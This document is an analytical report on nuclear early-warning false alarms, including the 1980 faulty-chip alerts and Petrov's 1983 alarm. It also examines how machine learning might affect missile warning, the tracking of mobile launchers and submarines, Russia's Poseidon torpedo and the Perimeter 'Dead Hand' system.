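The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". That is difficult to reconcile with the other accounts, and Hart and Goldwater record that nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference.

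NORAD set up a separate test centre, at a cost of $16 million, so that it would no longer test on the live system. GAO judged that this type of false alert should not happen again.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In the early summer of 1980, a chip that cost less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the communications equipment, and the sensors and the computers that analysed their data were working normally.

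Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the false alarms in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2023). On 28 May 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command briefly showed 2,020 missiles and a screen in Maryland showed 9,000, but nobody called a conference. The serious alarm came in the early hours of 3 June.

| Time | Event |
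|---|---|
| 2.25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2.27 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2.28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2.29 | Crews shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2.31 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2.37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
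| 2.39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference |
| 2.49 | The duty officer raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2.51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2.54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2.58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

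Officers at all four posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The senators concluded that the people had corrected the machine and that the country had never been close to nuclear war.

Podvig is less impressed, because if everyone thought the data were false, there was little reason to call the first conference and even less to raise it to a higher level ten minutes later. Hart and Goldwater explain the escalation as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, but it also set off the procedure that launched an aircraft.

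On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although the system was already suspect. It stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other posts had ended their conference. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a note written that day, describes the false information as almost identical to that of 3 June.

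GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during these false warnings. That description is fair if it refers to aircraft and crews. The record contains no evidence that anyone was close to ordering a launch, and the bomber crews could switch off their engines. The larger danger was that Soviet observers might notice American forces preparing to fly and raise their own alert.

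This episode is probably the source of a famous story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. An aide, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) places the call in November 1979, but Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm happened at the right time of night and Odom listened to the conference call.

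The repairs were simple. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and added a screen so that its own staff could finally see what it was sending to the other posts. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

### Petrov's alarm, September 1983

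In the popular account, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war on 26 September 1983 by dismissing a computer warning. Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile, then four more. Soviet relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

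Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, accepts Petrov's account of the night of the false alarm but does not accept the claim that avoiding war depended on him. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. Chatham House attributes the error more specifically to sunlight reflected onto the infrared sensors. The system had formally entered service only nine months before the false alarm.

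Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. The satellites' visual picture did not show a launch. He thought an attack out of nowhere was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew the system was new and unreliable. Chatham House adds that the computer had given its warning the highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious because he did not think such a high rating was justified in those conditions. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

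The alarm had probably reached Petrov's superiors before his assessment did, although in the popular account he decided whether to pass it on. It went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army and apparently to the General Staff, the top of the military command, and his assessment followed. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one.

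Several steps would still have separated the alarm from a launch. An officer at the General Staff would have had to validate the alarm and set up a call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If the leaders agreed, they could have issued a "preliminary command", which would have removed the block that physically prevented the system from carrying out a launch order in peacetime. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch.

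That last condition matters most, because a false alarm does not produce explosions. The Soviet Union planned to absorb the first strikes and then retaliate, partly because its radars could not detect an attack early enough for it to do anything else. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022) concludes that a preliminary command was the most drastic step the leadership would have taken. Chatham House also believes that the Soviet Union would have waited until it was under attack, so its statement that the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear war is hard to defend.

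Podvig's correction is convincing, but it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no Soviet documents on these incidents are available. Launching on a warning alone was also technically possible. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right, in its published doctrine, to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 the government widened this condition to include a massive launch of "air and space attack means". Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep opponents guessing, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. If the procedure has changed, a false alarm would be more dangerous today than in 1983.

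Other Soviet alarms more closely resembled the American ones. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East tried to impress a visiting party official by running a training program that simulated a missile attack from China. The alarm reached every higher command centre, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 missile command centres. The crew at only one centre obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake.

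A Russian alarm in January 1995 began when a radar correctly detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to consult his commanders, though Podvig doubts it.

### What AI would change, according to Podvig

As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said that AI should not be "in the loop" when leaders decide on nuclear use. Podvig uses the June 1980 alarms to question this popular reassurance. Officers and leaders already depend on information that computers have processed, and whether some of that processing counts as AI may be only a matter of degree.

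Keeping a person in the loop is also less of a safeguard than it seems. In 1980 the officers could see data directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. They had checklists for a threat but none for a machine producing nonsense. They also assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which made it hard to dismiss even an absurd warning. Podvig concludes that these assumptions and the design of the network matter more than whether the technology is old or uses AI.

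He does expect AI to make false warnings harder to identify. In 1980 a call to NORAD could settle whether a warning was real because NORAD knew where its figures came from. If the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system, the people at NORAD might not have known how the system reached it, and the call might not have settled the question.

This part of the argument is stronger than the claim that the technology hardly matters. Three clues exposed the faulty chip, and two of them were that the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. An AI system that turned bad data into one coherent picture, and sent it to every post, would remove both. The only clue left would be the raw sensor data, and automation bias would make the officers less likely to look at it.

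In 1980, a simple software rule could have spotted the contradiction faster than any officer, since the display showed hundreds of missiles that no sensor had detected. NORAD's repairs included ordinary error-checking programs that anybody could inspect, and they dealt with the fault without machine learning.

### What machine learning could add

The strongest argument for machine learning in early warning is that it could help sort sensor data. A warning satellite compares each source of heat with the patterns of known missiles, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Hart and Goldwater describe a constant struggle to keep the system sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding it with irrelevant detections. If a learned classifier had correctly explained 90% of the events behind those 3,703 routine conferences, the officers would have had to discuss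 only about 370.

Machine learning could also save time. If software cut the time needed to sort an alarm from two minutes to ten seconds, leaders with ten minutes to decide would gain almost two more. The extra time helps if they use it to check the warning, but it helps less if commanders plan for a faster response instead.

Sensor fusion should also reduce false alarms, as it did at Sandia's test fences. In missile warning, however, fusing satellite and radar data could weaken the check that each kind of sensor provides on the other.

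Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce one false warning of a mass attack a year, each lasting ten minutes, and their errors are independent. The two warnings overlap only if one starts within ten minutes of the other, a window of 20 minutes in a year of 525,600. This would happen about once in 26,000 years. Suppose also that one program combines both sets of data, and a fault in it shows a false attack once every ten years. Leaders who saw only the combined picture would get a convincing false warning about 2,600 times as often. These numbers are invented, but the risk of such a fault is why officers need to keep separate displays of the raw data.

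Better classification would have helped with only some of the past alarms. It might have recognised the sunlight in 1983 or the falling rocket body in 1979. It would not have stopped the faulty chip, which altered the message after the analysis was finished. It also would not have supplied the missing notice in 1995, when the radar correctly detected a rocket.

### No real attacks to learn from

No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, and no country can stage one, so developers have no examples that would show whether warning software can tell an attack from everything else. By contrast, they can train a detector at a fence on staged break-ins. They do have real examples of individual launches, because states test missiles and send rockets into space. They can use these to measure how well software recognises a rocket, identifies its type and predicts where it will land.

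Without real attacks, developers also cannot run the hundreds of trials needed to show that a detector rarely misses one. They can count false alarms, but showing that these are rare takes a long time. Five years without a false warning of a mass attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that such warnings occur less than once every 20 months or so on average. Showing that they occur less than once a century would take 300 years without one. A country has only one national warning system, so it cannot shorten this time by pooling data across many units, as the owner of 150 similar silos can. Engineers could run old recordings through new software much faster than real time, but the recordings contain only conditions that have already occurred.

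Simulated attacks are the obvious substitute for real ones in training a classifier, but the classifier could then mistake an exercise for an attack. The data behind NORAD's false warning in November 1979 came from an exercise, so a classifier trained on NORAD's exercises would probably have labelled it an attack, probably with high confidence. A classifier may also learn quirks of the simulator that a real attack would not have, and so do well in every test but fail in a real attack.

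A simulation also reflects its designers' beliefs about how a war would start. Petrov thought that five missiles were too few for a real attack, and a program trained on simulations of huge attacks might well have classified the warning as false too. But it would also classify a real five-missile attack as a false alarm. Infrared data cannot show whether an enemy would ever launch so few missiles, because that is a political judgement. Chatham House similarly notes that programmers cannot include every possible outcome.

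The officers handled the false data well in 1980, but Senators Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether they could have coped if a real attack had followed it, which is hard to simulate. An enemy might feed errors into the system on purpose, and officers who had learned to ignore a faulty screen could then ignore a true warning.

The safest early use of machine learning is therefore to identify rockets and suggest harmless explanations, both of which engineers could check against real launches. A model should not suppress a warning or declare an attack by itself, since nobody can measure how often it would be wrong.

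### How many Russian satellites still work

Cross-checking needs two working kinds of sensor, and reports in late 2025 suggested that Russia was losing one of them, its satellites. Russia has launched six of its current warning satellites, called Tundra, since 2015. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project counted three in operation in March 2025 (*Space segment of Russia's early-warning system*, 2025) and perhaps one in December (*The space segment of the Russian early-warning system*, 2025). Press reports, including NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025), repeated the December figure.

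Podvig had counted the working satellites by their orbital corrections. Russia's previous generation of satellites had to hold their orbits precisely, so a missed correction was a reliable sign of failure. Within days he partly withdrew the conclusion in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). The Tundra satellites can apparently spot missiles against the Earth's surface, which lets them drift more. Jonathan McDowell, who tracks spacecraft, noted that four of them had stayed roughly where they should be. Scott Tilley, another observer, found that all four had begun to shift west at about the same time, which looked like a planned manoeuvre. He also picked up normal radio activity from them.

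Four is therefore a better estimate than one, and the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Early warning* page lists four satellites that may have been working in January 2026. The figure is uncertain because radio signals suggest that a satellite is active but do not show that its infrared sensor works, and Podvig still thought the orbits did not look quite healthy. He had promised a clearer picture within months, but the project's *Blog archive* listed no newer satellite count by early December 2026.

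With four working satellites, the system should be able to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably require all ten satellites in the design.

Russia's radar network has gaps too. Ukrainian drones attacked the radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. In August 2026, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project reported in *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* that it could not establish whether they were working again.

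These gaps affect the risk of error less than they would in the United States. Russia managed without any warning satellites for about a year from autumn 2014. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Russia lost all its early-warning satellites* (2015) explains that satellites would add little decision time if the missiles came from submarines. An unnamed source quoted in The Moscow Times's *Russian nuclear missile detection capability limited by satellite launch delays* said that satellites detect a launch only about a minute before radars do. That seems too short for missiles launched from the American interior, which radars would detect much later. Having fewer satellites can even mean fewer false alarms, since the 1983 alarm came from a satellite.

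An officer who receives a false radar warning can dismiss it more confidently if a working satellite shows no launch. If the satellite isn't working, an empty display is very weak evidence that nothing was launched. Podvig (1994) made a similar point about the Soviet Union, which never finished its radar network and so could not always check one kind of sensor against the other. Russia's leaders can make a final check by waiting to see whether any nuclear explosions occur, but only if they are still willing to wait.

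Machine learning could help Russia make better use of its existing sensors, but it cannot replace data that no sensor collected. Software that filled a gap with an estimate would be especially dangerous if the screen did not distinguish estimates from detections. The cause of the gap also matters, because if drones disabled a radar during a confrontation with the United States, Russian officers might suspect that somebody had blinded it deliberately before a larger attack.

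## Uncrewed reconnaissance of nuclear forces, and the Poseidon torpedo

A state with gaps in its early warning can still deter an attack if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive one. Russia and China therefore keep some of their missiles on mobile launchers and, like the United States, others on submarines. Drones, uncrewed vessels and software that sorts images could make these weapons easier to find. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo that could travel for days while its commanders struggled to contact it.

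### Why hidden weapons matter

Leaders who expect a first strike to destroy their weapons have a reason to fire early, perhaps on a doubtful warning, whereas confidence in their second strike would let them wait and check. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, argues in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that a state's belief that its forces are vulnerable can be enough to push it to strike first in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, because they feared a surprise strike on their nuclear forces.

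An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly every weapon. If the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 35% with ten launchers (0.9¹⁰) but only 0.5% with 50. For a 95% chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each one. In practice the chances are linked, because a disguise that hides one launcher would probably hide others too. An attack would therefore be more likely either to succeed completely or to fail badly.

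### What it takes to track a launcher

To hit a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, distinguish it from other vehicles, track it and get a weapon there before it moves away. One sighting is not enough because it quickly goes out of date. The table uses an assumed launcher speed of 40 kilometres per hour in any direction.

| Time since last sighting | Distance it could have driven | Area it could be in |
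|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² |
| 1 hour | 40 km | 5,000 km² |
| 4 hours | 160 km | 80,000 km² |

The real areas would be smaller, since launchers mostly need roads. Four hours is roughly the average gap between passes by SkySat, a group of 21 commercial camera satellites, according to Fetter and Sankaran's *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024). SkySat's owner plans up to 30 passes a day, which would cut the gap to 48 minutes. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press assumed a gap of 24 minutes when they argued that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy.

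Even with a 24-minute gap, the attacker has to analyse the picture and deliver a weapon. If analysis takes six minutes and a land-based missile flies for 30, the sighting could be an hour old when the warhead arrives. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 5,000 square kilometres, which is more than one warhead can cover. A weapon that received new directions in flight would need to search a much smaller area, but only if a sensor kept the launcher in view.

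Satellite cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together for about 30% of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four would have been visible at the same time for only 64 hours.

Radar works at night and through cloud, and some radars can pick out moving vehicles. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a radar system for tracking mobile launchers. Watching a given area 75% of the time, in enough detail to show objects a metre across, would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Newer radar satellites cost $5–10 million, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would therefore take about 100 small ones, at a total of $500 million to $1 billion, which saves at most about half.

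Drones with radar could get a closer view, but they can't normally fly over an opponent's territory in peacetime, and air defences could shoot them down in a war.

The attacker then has to identify the launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an attacker could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

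Even an imperfect disguise would create many false targets. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 300,000 similar lorries, and a classifier recognises 99% of the launchers but wrongly flags 0.1% of the lorries. It would list 399 targets, 300 of them lorries. The owner could also hide a launcher's radio signals among those of hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters, and AI could help make the fake signals convincing.

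### Whether AI has made launchers findable

The argument that it has, or soon will, rests mainly on how fast software can search images and other data. The US military has funded research into using machine learning to detect preparations for missile launches by North Korea and other states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could threaten the balance that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

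Most of the detailed technical work reaches the opposite conclusion. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of papers on whether new technology could let major powers destroy each other's means of retaliation. It concludes that American prospects of limiting the damage from a rival's nuclear forces are "poor and declining". Fetter and Sankaran's paper is part of that set, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

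MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies assumed crews would operate mobile missiles badly, and that simple changes in how crews use them would keep the missiles safe. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, examined defences that China might use and questioned whether a proposed American radar system could track Chinese launchers persistently. But Li thought that some launchers might still not survive, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

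In 2021, experimental US Air Force target-recognition software was right only 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. It had learned from images of a single missile seen at an angle, but testers showed it several missiles seen from almost directly above. Today's models would probably do much better, but an attacker would have trouble finding out how much better, because a defender can save its best disguises for a war. The defender can also test them in advance on its own model, since inputs that deceive one model often deceive others.

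An attacker trying to destroy every launcher at once would also have no time to make corrections like those Patriot needed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused Patriot's tracking software, which needed 11 modifications before it worked against them.

Better software also can't remove cloud cover or make a missile fly faster. The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument where arsenals are large and varied, as in Russia and the United States, but their argument is weaker for a state with few launchers. SIPRI expects smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable. It also thinks that worries about American conventional weapons are probably one reason China is building more nuclear weapons.

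### Looking for submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). If an uncrewed vessel could detect a submarine ten kilometres away, it would cover 314 square kilometres. Watching 20 million square kilometres would take about 64,000 vessels, plus replacements for those recharging.

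Cheap underwater vehicles have short-range sensors and limited batteries. Gliders that draw energy from differences in water temperature last much longer but are too slow to follow a submarine. Horowitz and colleagues add that a vehicle must transmit what it finds. Underwater links are slow and short-range, and an opponent can jam a relay at the surface.

Satellites don't solve the problem of finding submarines either. A fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10–20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable waves.

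Narrow passages take fewer sensors to monitor, but only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through them to get within range of their main targets. China's land-based missiles can reach the same targets anyway.

Stefanick expects that over the next 20 years, new sensors and uncrewed vehicles will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain this equipment much more easily near home. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in defended waters close to their coasts. This reasoning is convincing for a long conflict, but those waters are also close to American allies, who can watch submarines leaving port. Stefanick considers crewed US attack submarines the main threat to these missile submarines.

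### Misreading the target, or the drone

If reconnaissance software mistakes a column of lorries for launchers leaving their base, a government could conclude that an attack is coming. A correct identification can mislead too, because launchers may leave their base to carry out an attack or to escape one. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a state preparing to strike first might look much like one preparing to respond to an attack it expects.

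The watched state may also misjudge why the machine is there, even if it works perfectly. An American underwater vehicle following a Chinese missile submarine during a crisis might be recording the submarine's sound, marking it for attack, or hunting for Chinese attack submarines and following the wrong one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that China would face a dilemma over how to respond if conventional forces, including uncrewed ones, threatened one of its missile submarines. China might also feel pressure to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. That could lead its opponents to follow its submarines even more closely.

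Destroying an uncrewed vehicle kills nobody, which makes it easier to decide to send one or to shoot at one. If the American vehicle disappeared, the United States might not know whether the vehicle had failed or China had sunk it.

These misjudgements can reinforce each other. For example, one state fears an attack and sends drones, and the other sees them and moves its launchers. Software correctly detects the movement, which makes the first state's leaders more afraid. But surveillance can also calm a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran note that better observation makes surprise less likely and can prevent governments from assuming the worst.

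There seems to be no well-documented public case of an uncrewed vehicle causing a nuclear crisis by shadowing another state's launchers or submarines. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran and gave the Iranian government access to sensitive technology. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is better evidence of how a state can lose a drone than of how a nuclear-armed state would interpret one. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine is more relevant because it has a wider condition on air and space attacks and, according to SIPRI, explicitly counts uncrewed aircraft among the means of attack.

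### What Poseidon is meant to do

Vladimir Putin confirmed in 2018 that Russia was developing the Poseidon torpedo, also called Status-6. A submarine would release it, and a small nuclear reactor would drive it across an ocean to strike a coastal city, a port or a group of aircraft carriers. Russia presents it as a way to retaliate despite American missile defences.

Published figures for the Poseidon vary. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. In October 2026 the Chinese outlet Phoenix, citing the Russian newspaper Izvestia, gave a length of about 20 metres and a speed of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 kilometres per hour). El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* reports a speed of up to 100 knots. Nobody outside Russia appears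 to have confirmed any of these figures.

Radio contact is difficult because seawater conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. In typical seawater, a signal with a frequency of f hertz loses about 63% of its strength every 250/√f metres. At 20,000 hertz, which is in the range navies use to reach submarines, that distance is only 1.8 metres. At 100 hertz it is 25 metres, but a torpedo 1,000 metres down would be 40 times that deep, and the signal would be far too weak to detect. Such low frequencies also carry very little information. Sound travels much farther under water, but an opponent could hear it too.

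To receive an order by radio, Poseidon would have to come close to the surface or send up an antenna. At depth it must steer, track its position, run its reactor and handle faults by itself.

These tasks don't require much intelligence. A Russian report from 2016 suggested that Poseidon might use AI to evade defences, but the naval analyst H.I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route because that is more reliable. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target. People would still decide whether to launch it, unlike in a fully automated retaliation system.

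### How far testing has got

In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that its reactor had started and run "for a certain period of time". The statement, as Nilsen quotes it, gives no distance, speed or depth. Putin was claiming a successful test of the launch and the engine, but his statement is not evidence that the whole weapon works.

The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine Russia designed to carry Poseidon, first went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs. It can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. The navy had not yet accepted it when El Cronista described its trials. Phoenix reported in October that tests of Poseidon were continuing, probably from an older submarine, the *Belgorod*, and that experts expected the first torpedoes to be on duty before 2030.

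The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* says there is no confirmation that Poseidon exists as a finished, deployable weapon, and that Russia can't test the complete weapon without risking an environmental disaster. The Insider also reports calculations showing that an underwater nuclear explosion cannot produce a catastrophic radioactive tsunami, although a Russian expert told Izvestia that Poseidon could cause a tsunami. A large nuclear explosion beside a coastal city would still be devastating.

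### Nuclear weapons without a crew

The US Air Force has been wary of putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. A 2013 report said that this "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that the Air Force might not consider it even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded its nuclear bombers and missiles, said of a new bomber, "I like the man in the loop". Russia may be more willing. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that the country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

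The best argument for uncrewed bombers is that they could give leaders more time. Leaders can recall a bomber after sending it towards its target, but they cannot recall a missile. An uncrewed bomber could also stay in the air longer than a crewed one. Horowitz and colleagues cite uncrewed flights of 80 hours, compared with a maximum of about 40 for B-2 crews. Leaders with bombers safely in the air would have less reason to fire their missiles on a doubtful warning.

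An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to take over if the radio link fails or an enemy hacks it. Programmers can tell the aircraft to fly home when it loses contact, but this does not always work. Cutting the link would make hacking harder, but it would also make it impossible to recall the aircraft.

Frequent patrols would make even a small failure rate serious. Keeping ten aircraft in the air all year would take about 1,100 flights of 80 hours each. If one flight in 1,000 ended in a crash or a loss of control, the owner should expect about one accident a year involving a nuclear-armed aircraft.

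The option of recall would be much less useful for Poseidon because the torpedo is so hard to contact. According to Horowitz and colleagues, at 70 knots it would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea and more than ten hours from near Bermuda. If the two sides agreed to stop fighting during that time, Russian leaders might be unable to call it back.

A long journey gives leaders time to change their minds only if they can still communicate with the weapon. Phoenix quotes a Russian expert who says that Poseidon could wait motionless in the sea and set off when it received a signal. If it could receive an order to start, its designers might also be able to let it receive an order to stop. Russia has not made public whether Poseidon can receive such an order.

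## Machines in the decision to launch: Perimeter and language-model trials

People would decide whether to launch Poseidon. The evidence suggests that Perimeter, a Soviet system that Russia still operates, also leaves the decision to people, in this case a crew in a bunker who could order a launch if their instruments showed that certain conditions held. Newspapers often call it Dead Hand and describe it instead as a computer that would fire Russia's missiles by itself after an attack.

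### How Perimeter would send a launch order

Soviet planners feared that an attack could kill the country's leaders before they ordered retaliation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book on Russia's nuclear forces, gives three conditions that would let a command post order a launch without them:

1. The supreme commander, normally the country's leader, has given permission in advance. This would probably happen together with the preliminary command, which prepares the system to carry a launch order.
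2. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory, apparently from ground tremors and other effects.
3. The command post's equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.

If all three conditions held, the duty crew at the central command post or a reserve one could send the launch order with their own codes. Perimeter is only one way of sending it. Its command rockets carry transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast the order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes while flying over the missile bases. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their own crews. Podvig (2026) adds in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that later versions can also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers.

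The United States had similar rockets during the Cold War. The War Zone's *This ICBM-Launched Satellite Could Transmit Nuclear Codes* describes a system that could broadcast launch orders from space for up to 30 minutes.

Automatic launch from the silos removes a human check. Nearly all the Soviet crews who received the false alert order of the mid-1970s recognised the mistake. A missile launched directly by a signal from a command rocket has no crew to catch such an error, so any safeguard has to work before the command rocket takes off.

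Under the ordinary Soviet launch procedure, the leader could not issue a launch order until the early warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader and the defence minister would both have had to order officers to generate that signal by hand. This made it harder for a leader to start a war alone, but a false signal would also have allowed the leader to order a launch.

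### Whether anyone has to press the button

Popular accounts of Perimeter have changed little since it became widely known. A radio interview published by KPBS (2009) introduced it as "a doomsday machine of sorts". The National Interest's *Russia's "Dead Hand" Nuclear Doomsday Weapon is Back* (2018) described missiles that would launch without a human pushing a button, and Rossiyskaya Gazeta still called it an automatic retaliation system in September 2026.

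Soviet planners considered having Perimeter launch its command rockets automatically. In the original design, the leader could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation while leaving leaders time to cancel after a false alarm. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the planners rejected the idea because they might have been unable to stop the process.

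The journalist David Hoffman gives a similar account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), in which Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but left the final decision to a few duty officers deep underground.

Sources disagree even on whether Perimeter has seismic or radiation sensors. According to the blog russiandefpolicy, Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces, described the system without mentioning any. Some writers believe that designers considered these sensors but never built them in. Without them, the crew would have to learn of the explosions in some other way.

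In September 2026, The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published stories from a joint investigation of Object 1335, a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. The investigators studied about 2.5 million documents and public records. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), they calculated that builders had bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the site. A Russian colonel wrote that the command post went on combat duty in 2023. Many news organisations took the findings to mean that Russia had revived Dead Hand, although Podvig points out that the Dossier Center's own story did not present them that way.

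Podvig agrees that the upgrade was significant but says it did not revive anything, because nothing had been switched off. A poster that the Dossier Center found dates the start of construction to 1982 and shows that the facility has been operating for some time. The steel is good evidence that Russia wants the command post to survive an attack, but it is not evidence about who would give the order to launch.

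Victor Khalin, a retired general who took part in the upgrade, wrote that the system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes, and that the site could carry out an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig replies that this capability already existed in the 1980s, although a Soviet document from that time shows that the military did not use the automatic mode. The document includes a complaint that a proposal for such a mode was getting too little attention. Even under that proposal, the military would have switched to automatic only in a crisis.

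This reply is hard to reconcile with Podvig's 2006 statement, reported by The Insider, that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Perhaps the equipment could always have worked automatically but commanders never allowed it to. Khalin's wording suggests that automatic operation is still possible, so it is safer to say that people are supposed to give the order than that the system cannot work without them.

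Podvig doubts that the difference between an officer and an automatic system matters much at this stage. An officer who follows the rule exactly, turning a key whenever a red light comes on, does little more than a wire from the light to the lock would. But an officer could notice that the sensors had reported nearby explosions when the ground had not moved, or might refuse to kill millions of people when launching could no longer save anyone. Planners who wanted retaliation to be certain would have seen that possible refusal as a reason to choose the automatic mode.

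### More time to wait, and a wrong input

Perimeter could make Soviet leaders more willing to wait out a doubtful warning, because surviving missiles could still launch even if the leaders were dead. It could have this effect while secret, because it only had to reassure the leaders themselves.

It is harder to show that Perimeter did reassure Soviet leaders. Podvig dates their policy of absorbing an attack before retaliating to the early 1970s, and KPBS dates Perimeter to 1984. The policy was therefore in place for more than a decade before Perimeter, which at most made it easier to trust.

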